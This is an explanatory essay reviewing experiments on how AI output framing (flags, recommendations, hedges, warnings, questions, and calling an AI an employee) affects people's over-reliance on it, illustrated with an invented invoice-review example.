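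The participants may have been less fair-minded than they appear in the top row. The summaries mentioned race and religion openly, in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim", which could have made people more careful. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out more prejudice.

### Did the flags help people judge, or did people ignore them?

Adam and colleagues also measured how much a recommendation or flag raised the odds that participants called the police. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI's output made no difference.

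| | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model, recommendation | 2.74* | 2.87* |
| Unbiased model, flag | 1.57* | 1.18 |
| Biased model, recommendation | 2.82* | 3.82* |
| Biased model, flag | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The flags weakened the influence of the unbiased model as well as the biased one. Non-experts hardly responded to flags from either model. They avoided copying the biased model's errors, but they would have done about as well without the AI. A company that used flags with an accurate system would lose most of the system's benefit.

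More encouragingly, the clinicians tended to follow the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, as people would if they could tell good advice from bad. However, the evidence is thin. The confidence interval for the unbiased flags runs from 1.04 to 2.38, so the true effect could be close to nothing, and a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the difference between the two models' flags is borderline statistically significant.

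Adam and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation. The biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have found that many police calls unreasonable. In that case, the clinicians noticed that the model recommended the police too often, but not necessarily which recommendations were wrong.

When comparing flags with recommendations, finding a significant bias in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. By the same rough calculation, flags led to significantly less religious bias than recommendations did, among both clinicians and non-experts, but the difference in racial bias could be due to chance. It is much clearer that both clinicians and non-experts followed the biased model less closely when it used flags.

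The two forms of output also differed in more than wording. People who saw recommendations got one for every call, including calls where the model recommended medical help, while people who saw flags got nothing for those calls. A group that read "our model has found no sign of violence" for those calls would have made the comparison cleaner.

The effect is still surprisingly large for such a small change. Participants already knew to call the police if a man might be violent, so getting from "risk of violence" to "call the police" took one easy step. Perhaps people who are told of a risk go back to the summary to look for it, while people who are told the answer have no reason to look. Adam and colleagues didn't record what participants read or thought, so this is a guess.

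The participants responded between May and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared and when GPT-2 was already two years old. They received advice as a single line without reasons. People who now get fluent, well-argued answers from AI every day might respond differently to a bare flag or recommendation. No one appears to have published a direct replication with a newer model, so the result still rests on one experiment with one kind of decision.

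### Status displays and command displays

Cockpit designers distinguish status displays, which describe what is happening, from command displays, which prescribe a response. In an early comparison of the two approaches, reported in 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them with the help of an automated aid. People did about equally well with status information or a recommendation when the aid was accurate, but those who had only status information did better when the aid was unreliable.

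*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes a simulator test of both kinds of display with pilots dealing with ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was; nine had a command display, which showed how to respond; and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four, according to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote. The information on the displays was accurate 70% of the time.

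Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no display, especially with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but these figures don't separate the two displays.

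On those figures, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to a stall in about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid.

This partly supports the crisis-line result. Errors did less damage when the system described the problem, but the descriptions still did harm here, whereas the biased flags in the crisis-line study had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that pilots couldn't check the status display. Bragg and colleagues point out that a pilot can't always see the tailplane and has few other cues to how ice is affecting the aircraft. The crisis-line participants could read the whole call summary. By this reasoning, descriptive output should work well for invoice 4417 if the employee can open the supplier's last invoice and compare the bank details herself. It should work less well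 for "Supplier risk: high", which she has no way to check.

Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These conditions can conflict, since a pilot may have only two seconds to act when a mistake would be very severe, and the experiment can't show which should take priority.

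Pilots can't tell from a system's overall reliability whether it is right this time. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a follow-up with 30 instructor pilots. Those who saw the system's confidence continually updated had fewer icing-related stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

### Separating better judgement from readiness to accept

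The non-experts on the crisis line and the clinicians may both have copied fewer errors, but for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell signals from noise, can measure this difference. Suppose each draft entry looks more or less right to the employee. Correct drafts tend to look better than wrong ones, but not always, so she needs a cut-off. She accepts the drafts above it and rejects the rest.

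Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the typical impression that correct drafts make and the typical impression that wrong drafts make. It measures how well she can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off. It measures her general readiness to accept drafts, whether or not they are right. The formulas are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

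H is the share of correct drafts she accepts, and F is the share of wrong drafts she accepts. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. If she accepts correct and wrong drafts at the same rate, d′ is 0, however many she accepts. A c of 0 means she leans neither way, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting.

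In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI model that was right about 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with an explanation for each verdict.

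Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed it on 67.8% of the trials where it was right and 56.2% of the trials where it was wrong, overriding it on the other 43.8%. Converting the two follow rates to z-scores gives Z(0.678) = 0.462 and Z(0.562) = 0.156. Their difference gives a d′ of about 0.31, and the negative of half their sum gives a c of about −0.31.

Participants who saw everything followed correct advice 77.4% of the time and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, so they followed it the other 64.6%. Z(0.774) = 0.752 and Z(0.646) = 0.375, which gives a d′ of about 0.38 and a c of about −0.56. The next table compares these results with the three situations from the invented example of 100 draft invoices.

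| | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Cars: separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |
| Invoices: at the outset | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Invoices: accepts less | 71% | 60% | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| Invoices: detects more | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |

In the car experiment, the additional information barely changed people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′), but it made them more willing to accept the AI's conclusion, right or wrong (c). If each trial counts as an independent observation, chance could easily produce the 0.07 difference in d′, but the change in c is much too large to be due to chance.

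This doesn't show up in the share of correct decisions, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right, not because they judged better. They would have scored 75% by agreeing every time. If the AI had been right about only half the cars, the same acceptance rates would have produced about 56% correct decisions with either display.

The invoice rows show the opposite case. When the employee starts rejecting drafts indiscriminately, c rises towards 0 and she stops more errors, but d′ falls from 0.80 to 0.31. Rejecting some drafts more or less at random moves her cut-off and also discards part of what she knew. If she instead detects more errors, d′ more than doubles. A designer who replaces recommendations with flags should hope for that increase, but Adam and colleagues can't show whether it happened, because they don't report which decisions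 on the crisis calls were right.

Mishra and colleagues varied how much of the AI's reasoning people saw but kept the wording the same. Every participant saw the verdict "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". Grammatically, these words describe the car and don't tell anyone what to do, yet people followed more than half of the wrong verdicts. The verdicts were also the two answers participants had to choose between, so people could copy them without further thought.

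Whether the output supplies the answer may therefore matter more than whether it is phrased as a description. "This invoice is fraudulent" is a description, but it leaves the employee little to decide, whereas "The bank details changed last week" gives her a reason to investigate. If her company requires staff to hold every flagged invoice, a flag also amounts to an instruction. Adam and colleagues mention that some courts, for example, translate risk scores directly into recommendations about whether to release people before trial.

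More description can also persuade people for poor reasons. When the AI reached the same verdict from the photographs as from the specifications, showing participants this agreement raised the share of correct advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants treated agreement as evidence that the AI was right, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, showing participants the conflict did not change what they did.

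### Does a recommendation change how much evidence people need?

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection to compare AI recommendations with an alternative that leaves the conclusion to the person. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, despite misleading words that seemed to fit. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group, called "hypothesis-driven", could explore the evidence and its ambiguities but received no recommendation.

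Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people in all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme. Compared with having no AI, c was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, by 0.34 with an explanation and by 0.21 with tools for exploring alternatives. When the AI gave no recommendation, c was lower by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. As in the car experiment, explaining the advice seems to have made people require less evidence.

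Unlike the criterion in the worked example, the one here measures how readily people say that a theme was present, not how readily they agree with the AI. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to declare a match because software proposed one. Her overall accuracy could stay the same while she accuses more innocent people and misses fewer guilty ones.

This shift may not have been harmful in the experiment itself. People without AI had a cut-off (c) of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to report a theme and must have missed many. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best cut-off would be 0, and recommendations moved people towards it. The shift, which Benk and Miller describe as a hidden bias, might have partly corrected a bias people already had. In forensic work, a false accusation is usually worse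 than a missed match, so a high cut-off would be appropriate and the shift would be more worrying.

The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is also uncertain. The difference in c between the plain-recommendation group and the hypothesis-driven group was only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference from the hypothesis-driven group is stronger for recommendations with explanations. People also took longer without a recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain one. For an employee reviewing 200 invoices, that would add more than an hour.

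Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle, not professionals. The experts had higher d′ than novices, but their c was no different. This means that both groups needed similar amounts of evidence on average, but showing that recommendations affected them equally would require comparing the size of the shift in each group. Still, the result agrees with the crisis-line experiment, where clinicians copied the biased model's errors about as readily as everyone else.

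### What people stop looking for

Both d′ and c depend on people's responses to something they are shown, but an AI can also influence people through what it leaves out. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied this with 18 medical students and graduates, who highlighted each symptom, drug or procedure in doctors' notes and matched it to a standard medical term. Matching can be hard because abbreviations are ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

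In the second stage of the study, software had already highlighted some of the words and proposed a term for each, which participants could accept, change or delete. The typical participant let through only 17% of the wrong terms, but individual rates ranged from 8% to 58% and had no clear connection with how good people were at the task. Some of the errors they missed were odd, such as matching a patient's persistent cough to "persistence" in the sense of mental perseverance, which ten people accepted.

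The larger problem was with words the software had not highlighted. People who worked with suggestions found a median of 58% of these, compared with 74% for people without them. Only three people worked without suggestions at this stage, so that comparison is weak. But Levy and colleagues also compared participants' results with their own earlier results, from when nobody had suggestions of this kind. The people who now had suggestions found 12% fewer of the harder items on average, while those who still had none found 4% more.

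None of them seems to have noticed. In the exit survey, everyone who had suggestions said they made the remaining items easier to find. One participant reported double-checking for parts "that were not annotated", but found only 37% of the harder items, down from 63%. A designer relying on these reports would have concluded that the suggestions freed people to concentrate on the difficult cases.

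Levy and colleagues propose withholding the suggestions until one person has gone through the notes unaided, then having a second person add anything the software found that the first person missed. For a sample of its invoices, an accounts department could similarly show the assistant's draft only after the employee has recorded her own entry. That would use up most of the time the assistant saves, so it probably makes sense only for large payments or for checking how well the assistant works.

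The same problem could affect descriptive output. If the payables assistant flags the bank details on invoice 4417, the employee will probably check them but may miss that the supplier has also billed twice for the same delivery. If it flags nothing on invoice 4418, she may assume the invoice is fine. Adam and colleagues' participants also received calls without flags, but they had only one question to answer about each man. An invoice can contain many kinds of error, and the assistant flags only the ones it detects.

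## Do hedges, warnings and questions make people check AI output more?

A company may want its AI system to recommend an action, even if people would copy fewer errors from a description alone. The company can still add words that encourage checking, such as a hedge, a warning about errors or a question. "Suggests" might already work as a hedge, because it can mean that the employee is free to refuse, that the AI is unsure, or both. The table gives one sentence for each combination.

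| | The AI seems sure | The AI seems unsure |
|---|---|---|
| She may refuse | "Invoice 4417 is a duplicate, and you can review it or return it to the queue." | "Invoice 4417 may be a duplicate, and you can review it or return it to the queue." |
| She may not refuse | "Invoice 4417 is a duplicate, and you must review it before payment." | "Invoice 4417 may be a duplicate, and you must review it before payment." |

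The bottom-right sentence makes sense, since doubt about an invoice is a reason to insist that someone checks it. But "suggests" is a poor way to express both the doubt and the requirement. If a designer uses it to convey doubt, the employee might think the review is optional and skip it. She might also distrust a reliable draft when the designer only meant to be polite.

### Hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could answer from memory. Participants could look things up anywhere. One group had no AI, while the other three saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which linked to sources. The answers were lightly edited output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers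 began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

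People without AI never saw its answers, so their agreement rate shows how often they reached the same answer on their own.

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. General hedges such as "It's not clear" had smaller effects in the same directions, which could be due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

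The rise in accuracy suggests that people got better at spotting errors. The AI was right only half the time, so rejecting more of its answers at random would have lowered accuracy towards 50%. With first-person hedges, accuracy instead rose by about 9 percentage points. Hedges also led some people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others.

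Kim and colleagues also analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. This analysis was exploratory, and the figures come from several statistical models, so comparisons between groups are rough.

| | Answered correctly when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| General hedges: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
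| General hedges: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| First-person hedges: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedges: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

A general hedge made people reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) was, if anything, lower for hedged answers (0.91) than for unhedged ones (1.18), so the hedge seems only to have made people accept fewer answers. A first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") barely changed d′ (1.29 compared with 1.26). But people who saw this hedge seem to have judged both hedged and unhedged answers better than people who never saw a hedge, whose d′ was about 0.76. Perhaps reading it a few times makes people more careful with everything a system produces.

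The figures show little sign that hedges backfire by making unhedged answers look safe, though one participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." People in the general group caught about as many errors in unhedged answers as people who never saw a hedge. But every group that saw the AI's wrong answers did worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

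The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, hedges lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when it was wrong. At these rates, hedging answers at random improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the limit is about 57%. The payables assistant in the invented example gets 80 of 100 drafts right, so random hedges would lower accuracy overall. To help, hedges would have to appear mainly on the drafts most likely to be wrong, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the doubts language models expressed were a poor guide to their actual errors.

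People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). Most participants thought the AI hedged because it had trouble answering the question, which is what a designer would want them to think. A few thought it hedged to avoid blame, or in one participant's words, "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". More people might think this in an accounts department where every notification carried the same hedge.

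The answers date from July 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used ChatGPT-5 to answer logic questions from a law school admission test, but showed its uncertainty as numerical probabilities, which people may read differently from "I'm not sure". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites mixed evidence on the links that hedges might send people to. In some studies, access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but in another, citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

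### An assistant that writes hesitantly

An AI can also write hesitant text without expressing doubt about its own output. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024), 738 people wrote an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and the others had GPT-4 suggest how to continue whenever they paused. Its suggestions were in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. They were text for the email, so a hesitant suggestion made the writer sound unsure about deserving the promotion.

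The self-assured assistant wrote 55% of the characters in participants' final emails on average, compared with 45% for the hesitant one. Kadoma and colleagues call this share "AI reliance", but it doesn't measure over-reliance because the suggestions were not right or wrong. Participants may have accepted more of the self-assured suggestions because a confident tone suits an email asking for a promotion.

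People who used the hesitant assistant felt more in control of both the writing process and the final message. About 61% reported a lot or a great deal of control over the process, compared with about 48% of those who used the self-assured assistant. The assistant's style also affected how much people felt the message was theirs.

One possible reason is that people with the hesitant assistant wrote more of the email themselves. If so, the same might not happen with invoice 4417, where the employee has the same draft to accept or reject with or without a hedge. The experiment shows that people accept less text from a hesitant assistant, but it does not show whether they would notice more of its mistakes.

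### Warnings about errors

A hedge applies to one answer, whereas a warning tells people in advance that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first phase, a simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It gave the wrong answer for 10 of them, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

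In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither statement. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included a group that read the warning but worked without the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

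| | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: no AI | 4% | 6% |

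Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the success rate. The averages in their first experiment are consistent with this advice, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the phase with the AI. They also cite an earlier study that found no difference between the two ways of stating the same rate.

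The same general warning reduced copying in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Once the AI was off in the third experiment, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never used it, but warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from adopting the bias. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly. Still, people who read about the AI's errors made fewer errors of their own afterwards in all three experiments, so the warning probably gives some protection.

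Where warnings worked, they seem to have helped people spot the AI's errors. In the first experiment, all three groups made similarly few mistakes on the samples that the AI classified correctly, so the students who copied fewer errors had not become suspicious of all the AI's answers. People working without AI rarely misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong, so these errors were easy to spot, and a warning only had to make students look carefully.

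The warning had much less effect on cases with no right answer. After the AI was turned off, participants also saw samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, warned participants leaned towards the AI's earlier bias on these samples about as much as the other participants did. A warning might therefore help the employee catch a wrong account number on invoice 4417, which she can look up, but not help her with a borderline choice between two expense accounts.

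People also don't seem to copy errors simply because they overestimate the AI's accuracy. They may know it is sometimes wrong and still not check its draft. In the first experiment, students who had no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, when it was actually about 17%. Their estimate was closer than those of the other two groups, yet they copied the most errors. In the second experiment, about 82% of people who had no warning said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

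Warnings can also mislead. Vicente and Matute describe a study in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias. If the payables assistant improves but its warning stays the same, employees might keep rejecting good drafts.

### Questions that prompt thought and questions that set the agenda

The assistant could ask the employee, "Do the bank details on invoice 4417 match this supplier's last invoice?" instead of telling her that a draft may be wrong. She has to look before she can answer. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 204 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. Some got explanations from an AI, some got the same kind of information as questions, and some had no help. Those who got questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than either of the other groups.

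Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* describes a statement that used one player's stabbing of another after losing as evidence that violent video games cause aggression. The AI asked whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. A reader who thinks about that for a moment will find the flaw without being told. MIT Media Lab's project page on the research, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

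This is evidence that questions help people detect errors in a text, but not that they help people detect an AI's errors. The AI in the experiment was always right, so its questions always pointed towards a real flaw or away from an imaginary one. The example question about video games also strongly suggests the answer "no". If such questions also made people doubt valid statements, part of the improvement on flawed ones would only reflect people accepting fewer statements overall. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that people did not reject more of the valid statements.

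Other questions collect information so that the AI can do the work. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResQ, a system that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions. If a manager emails an employee to ask them to take charge of the company's fixed assets, the questions might cover whether the employee is willing and whether the annual inventory check is a problem. The employee picks answers or adds their own, and GPT-4o then drafts a reply for them to edit.

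In a laboratory experiment, 12 people in Japan each replied to emails with ResQ, with an AI that they had to instruct in their own words, and without AI. They worked faster with ResQ and found it easier to understand what the sender wanted. But they felt less in control of the content than with either of the other methods, and less as if they had written the reply themselves, even though ResQ kept asking what they wanted. Asking people what they want evidently isn't enough to make them feel in control, at least when the AI writes the questions, the options and the first draft.

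Eight people then used ResQ for their own formal emails over five days. Three felt less agency and control. One of them said they had gone from being an author to being an editor, and another compared the process to an assembly line. The other five didn't notice a loss of control, and some explained that they had checked the content carefully or replaced words they wouldn't normally use. It's unclear from their comments whether editing preserved their sense of control or whether people who already felt in control edited more.

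A question can make people think, but whoever asks it chooses what they think about. Searle classifies questions as directives because asking one is an attempt to get the hearer to answer. Like a flag, a question about the bank details on invoice 4417 may draw the employee's attention away from other errors. A multiple-choice question narrows her attention further. For example, "Which account should this go to, office supplies or equipment?" presupposes that the company should pay the invoice.

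One field participant said that ResQ's questions stopped them from missing requests when an email contained several. This helps if the AI finds every request, but if it misses one, a person working from its list of questions may miss it too. Another participant worried that they would eventually stop reviewing emails at all. Miura and colleagues did not measure how many of the AI's omissions people caught, so their experiments can't show whether such questions help people notice errors.

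An open question, such as "What would make you reject this invoice?", would give the employee more say over what to check. It would also take longer to answer, and someone who sees it 40 times a day might start typing "nothing" out of habit.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A company can change the order of the work instead of the wording, so that people record their own decision before they see the AI's. This is meant to make them less likely to copy a wrong answer, because they will have already thought about the case.

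In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested this with 300 people, 298 of whom finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using the student's grades, exams and background. A simulated AI was right about 11 students and wrong about four. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the rest made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

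Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction significantly increased over-reliance in Spillner and colleagues' study, although they summarise the result only as no evidence that it reduces over-reliance. The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who had decided first. For example, if 40% of people would agree with a particular wrong prediction when they saw it immediately, about 51% would agree with it after making their own. Overall agreement with the AI also rose slightly, though that could be due to chance.

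People who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer in about a third of cases. Across all participants, 73% of final answers were correct, the same as for the AI alone. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's view. Perhaps they also felt that they had done their checking and could safely defer.

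Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the opposite. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they decided first. In the other, deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Radiologists may have had more reason to trust their first judgement than people guessing which students would drop out. The new result also depends on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone, and a different four might have changed it.

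Hiding the assistant's draft until the employee records her own entry, an option mentioned earlier for a sample of invoices, may therefore not protect her from the draft's errors. But unlike a hedge or warning, it would give the department a record of how often she was right before she saw the draft and changed her mind.

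## Does calling the AI a tool, an employee or a superior change how people check its work?

The words around an AI's output also imply what position the AI holds. "Assigned" implies a superior, since people don't usually assign work to their boss. "Proposes" suits a colleague or a subordinate, and "output" suits a tool. A company could present the same draft entry for invoice 4417 as output from the payables software, a proposal from an AI accounts clerk named Alex, or a job assigned by the employee's AI supervisor.

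Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. About 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. They illustrate the practice with an imaginary accounts payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It reads invoices, drafts approval memos and recommends whether to pay, but it can't release a payment until a human manager signs off.

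The label might affect how carefully a manager checks the AI's work, because it changes whose mistake an error seems to be. Wiles compares AI to a spreadsheet in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet thinks, "I made a mistake." If they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may feel that Steve made the mistake. They would then have less reason to look for errors.

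### Identical documents from three supposed authors

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the managers to an experiment. Of the 857 who took part, 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents.

Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but with one of three introductions. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The third read much the same about Alex, a human employee.

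On average, the label did not significantly affect how well managers found errors, whether they asked for another review or how much responsibility they took. The table shows the results for an AI tool and how they changed when the author was called an AI employee. The last two columns cover only managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart.

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | AI on chart: AI tool | AI on chart: change with AI employee |
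|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Planted errors found | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility placed on themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility placed on the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

F1 combines recall, the share of planted errors that a manager found, with precision, the share of her flags that marked real errors. The formula is:

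F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the invented example of 100 draft invoices, the employee's F1 score starts at 0.29. It rises to 0.31 if she only accepts fewer drafts, and to 0.67 if she gets better at detecting errors. F1 is more useful here than a count of the errors caught because indiscriminate suspicion raises it only slightly.

The 95% confidence interval for the average result rules out a fall in F1 of more than about 8%, so calling an AI an employee probably doesn't make checking much worse in a typical group of managers like these. On average, managers also checked a human employee's documents no better than an AI tool's.

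### Managers whose companies list AI agents

However, managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts had a 16% lower F1 score when they thought an AI employee had written the documents than when they thought they had used an AI tool. They found about 30% of the planted errors instead of 37%. The share of their flags that were correct also seems to have fallen, from 70% to about 62%. If these managers had only become more lenient, they would have flagged fewer things but should have been right at least as often. The fall in both measures suggests that they checked less well.

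They were also 44% more likely to ask for another review (72% versus 50%). Wiles and colleagues had first asked managers whether they wanted another review with no reward or penalty attached, and almost everyone did. In the next version, managers who asked for one gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had.

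According to the Japanese HeadTopics news report *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, the researchers call this a "hot potato effect", after the children's game in which nobody wants to be left holding the potato. Wiles told HRD that the managers seemed to feel the work already wasn't their job.

Asking for help was usually the right choice. Most managers probably caught fewer than half the errors, so anyone who asked for help more often would be right more often. In organisations with AI on the organisation chart, managers' requests for help matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often when the author was an AI employee. The experiment can't show whether these managers recognised that they had checked badly or just wanted someone else to deal with it.

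A second review could also make up for the worse first one. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and managers who ask for a review have missed as many errors as those who don't. With the AI tool, 63% of errors survive the first check and half the documents get a second check, leaving about 51% of the errors. With the AI employee, 70% survive the first check but 72% of the documents get a second, which also leaves about 51%. On these assumptions, the company ends up with about as many errors with the AI employee as with the AI tool, but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 documents.

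That calculation depends on the second reviewer checking properly. In an accounts department, the second reviewer would probably see the same label on invoice 4417 as the first reviewer did. She might also assume her colleague had already found the obvious errors.

### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

If 23% of the managers came from organisations with AI on their org chart, as in the full survey, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each supposed author. Its results are therefore much less certain than those for all 813 managers. The evidence is weakest for the shift in responsibility, where the difference between these managers and the others was significant only at the 10% level.

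It also matters whether the researchers planned this subgroup analysis before they saw the data. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment three days before it started. The public entry lists the three supposed authors, the characteristics balanced across the groups, such as how often managers used AI, and five groups of outcomes, which include error detection and requests for further review but not accountability. It doesn't mention organisational charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so readers can't confirm from the public record that the subgroup analysis was preregistered.

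Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in the technology industry and by company size. None of these divisions produced the same pattern, which the researchers take as evidence that the organisational chart itself matters. However, the more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. After a rough correction for four divisions, the difference in requests for review is still hard to explain by chance, but chance could explain the difference in F1.

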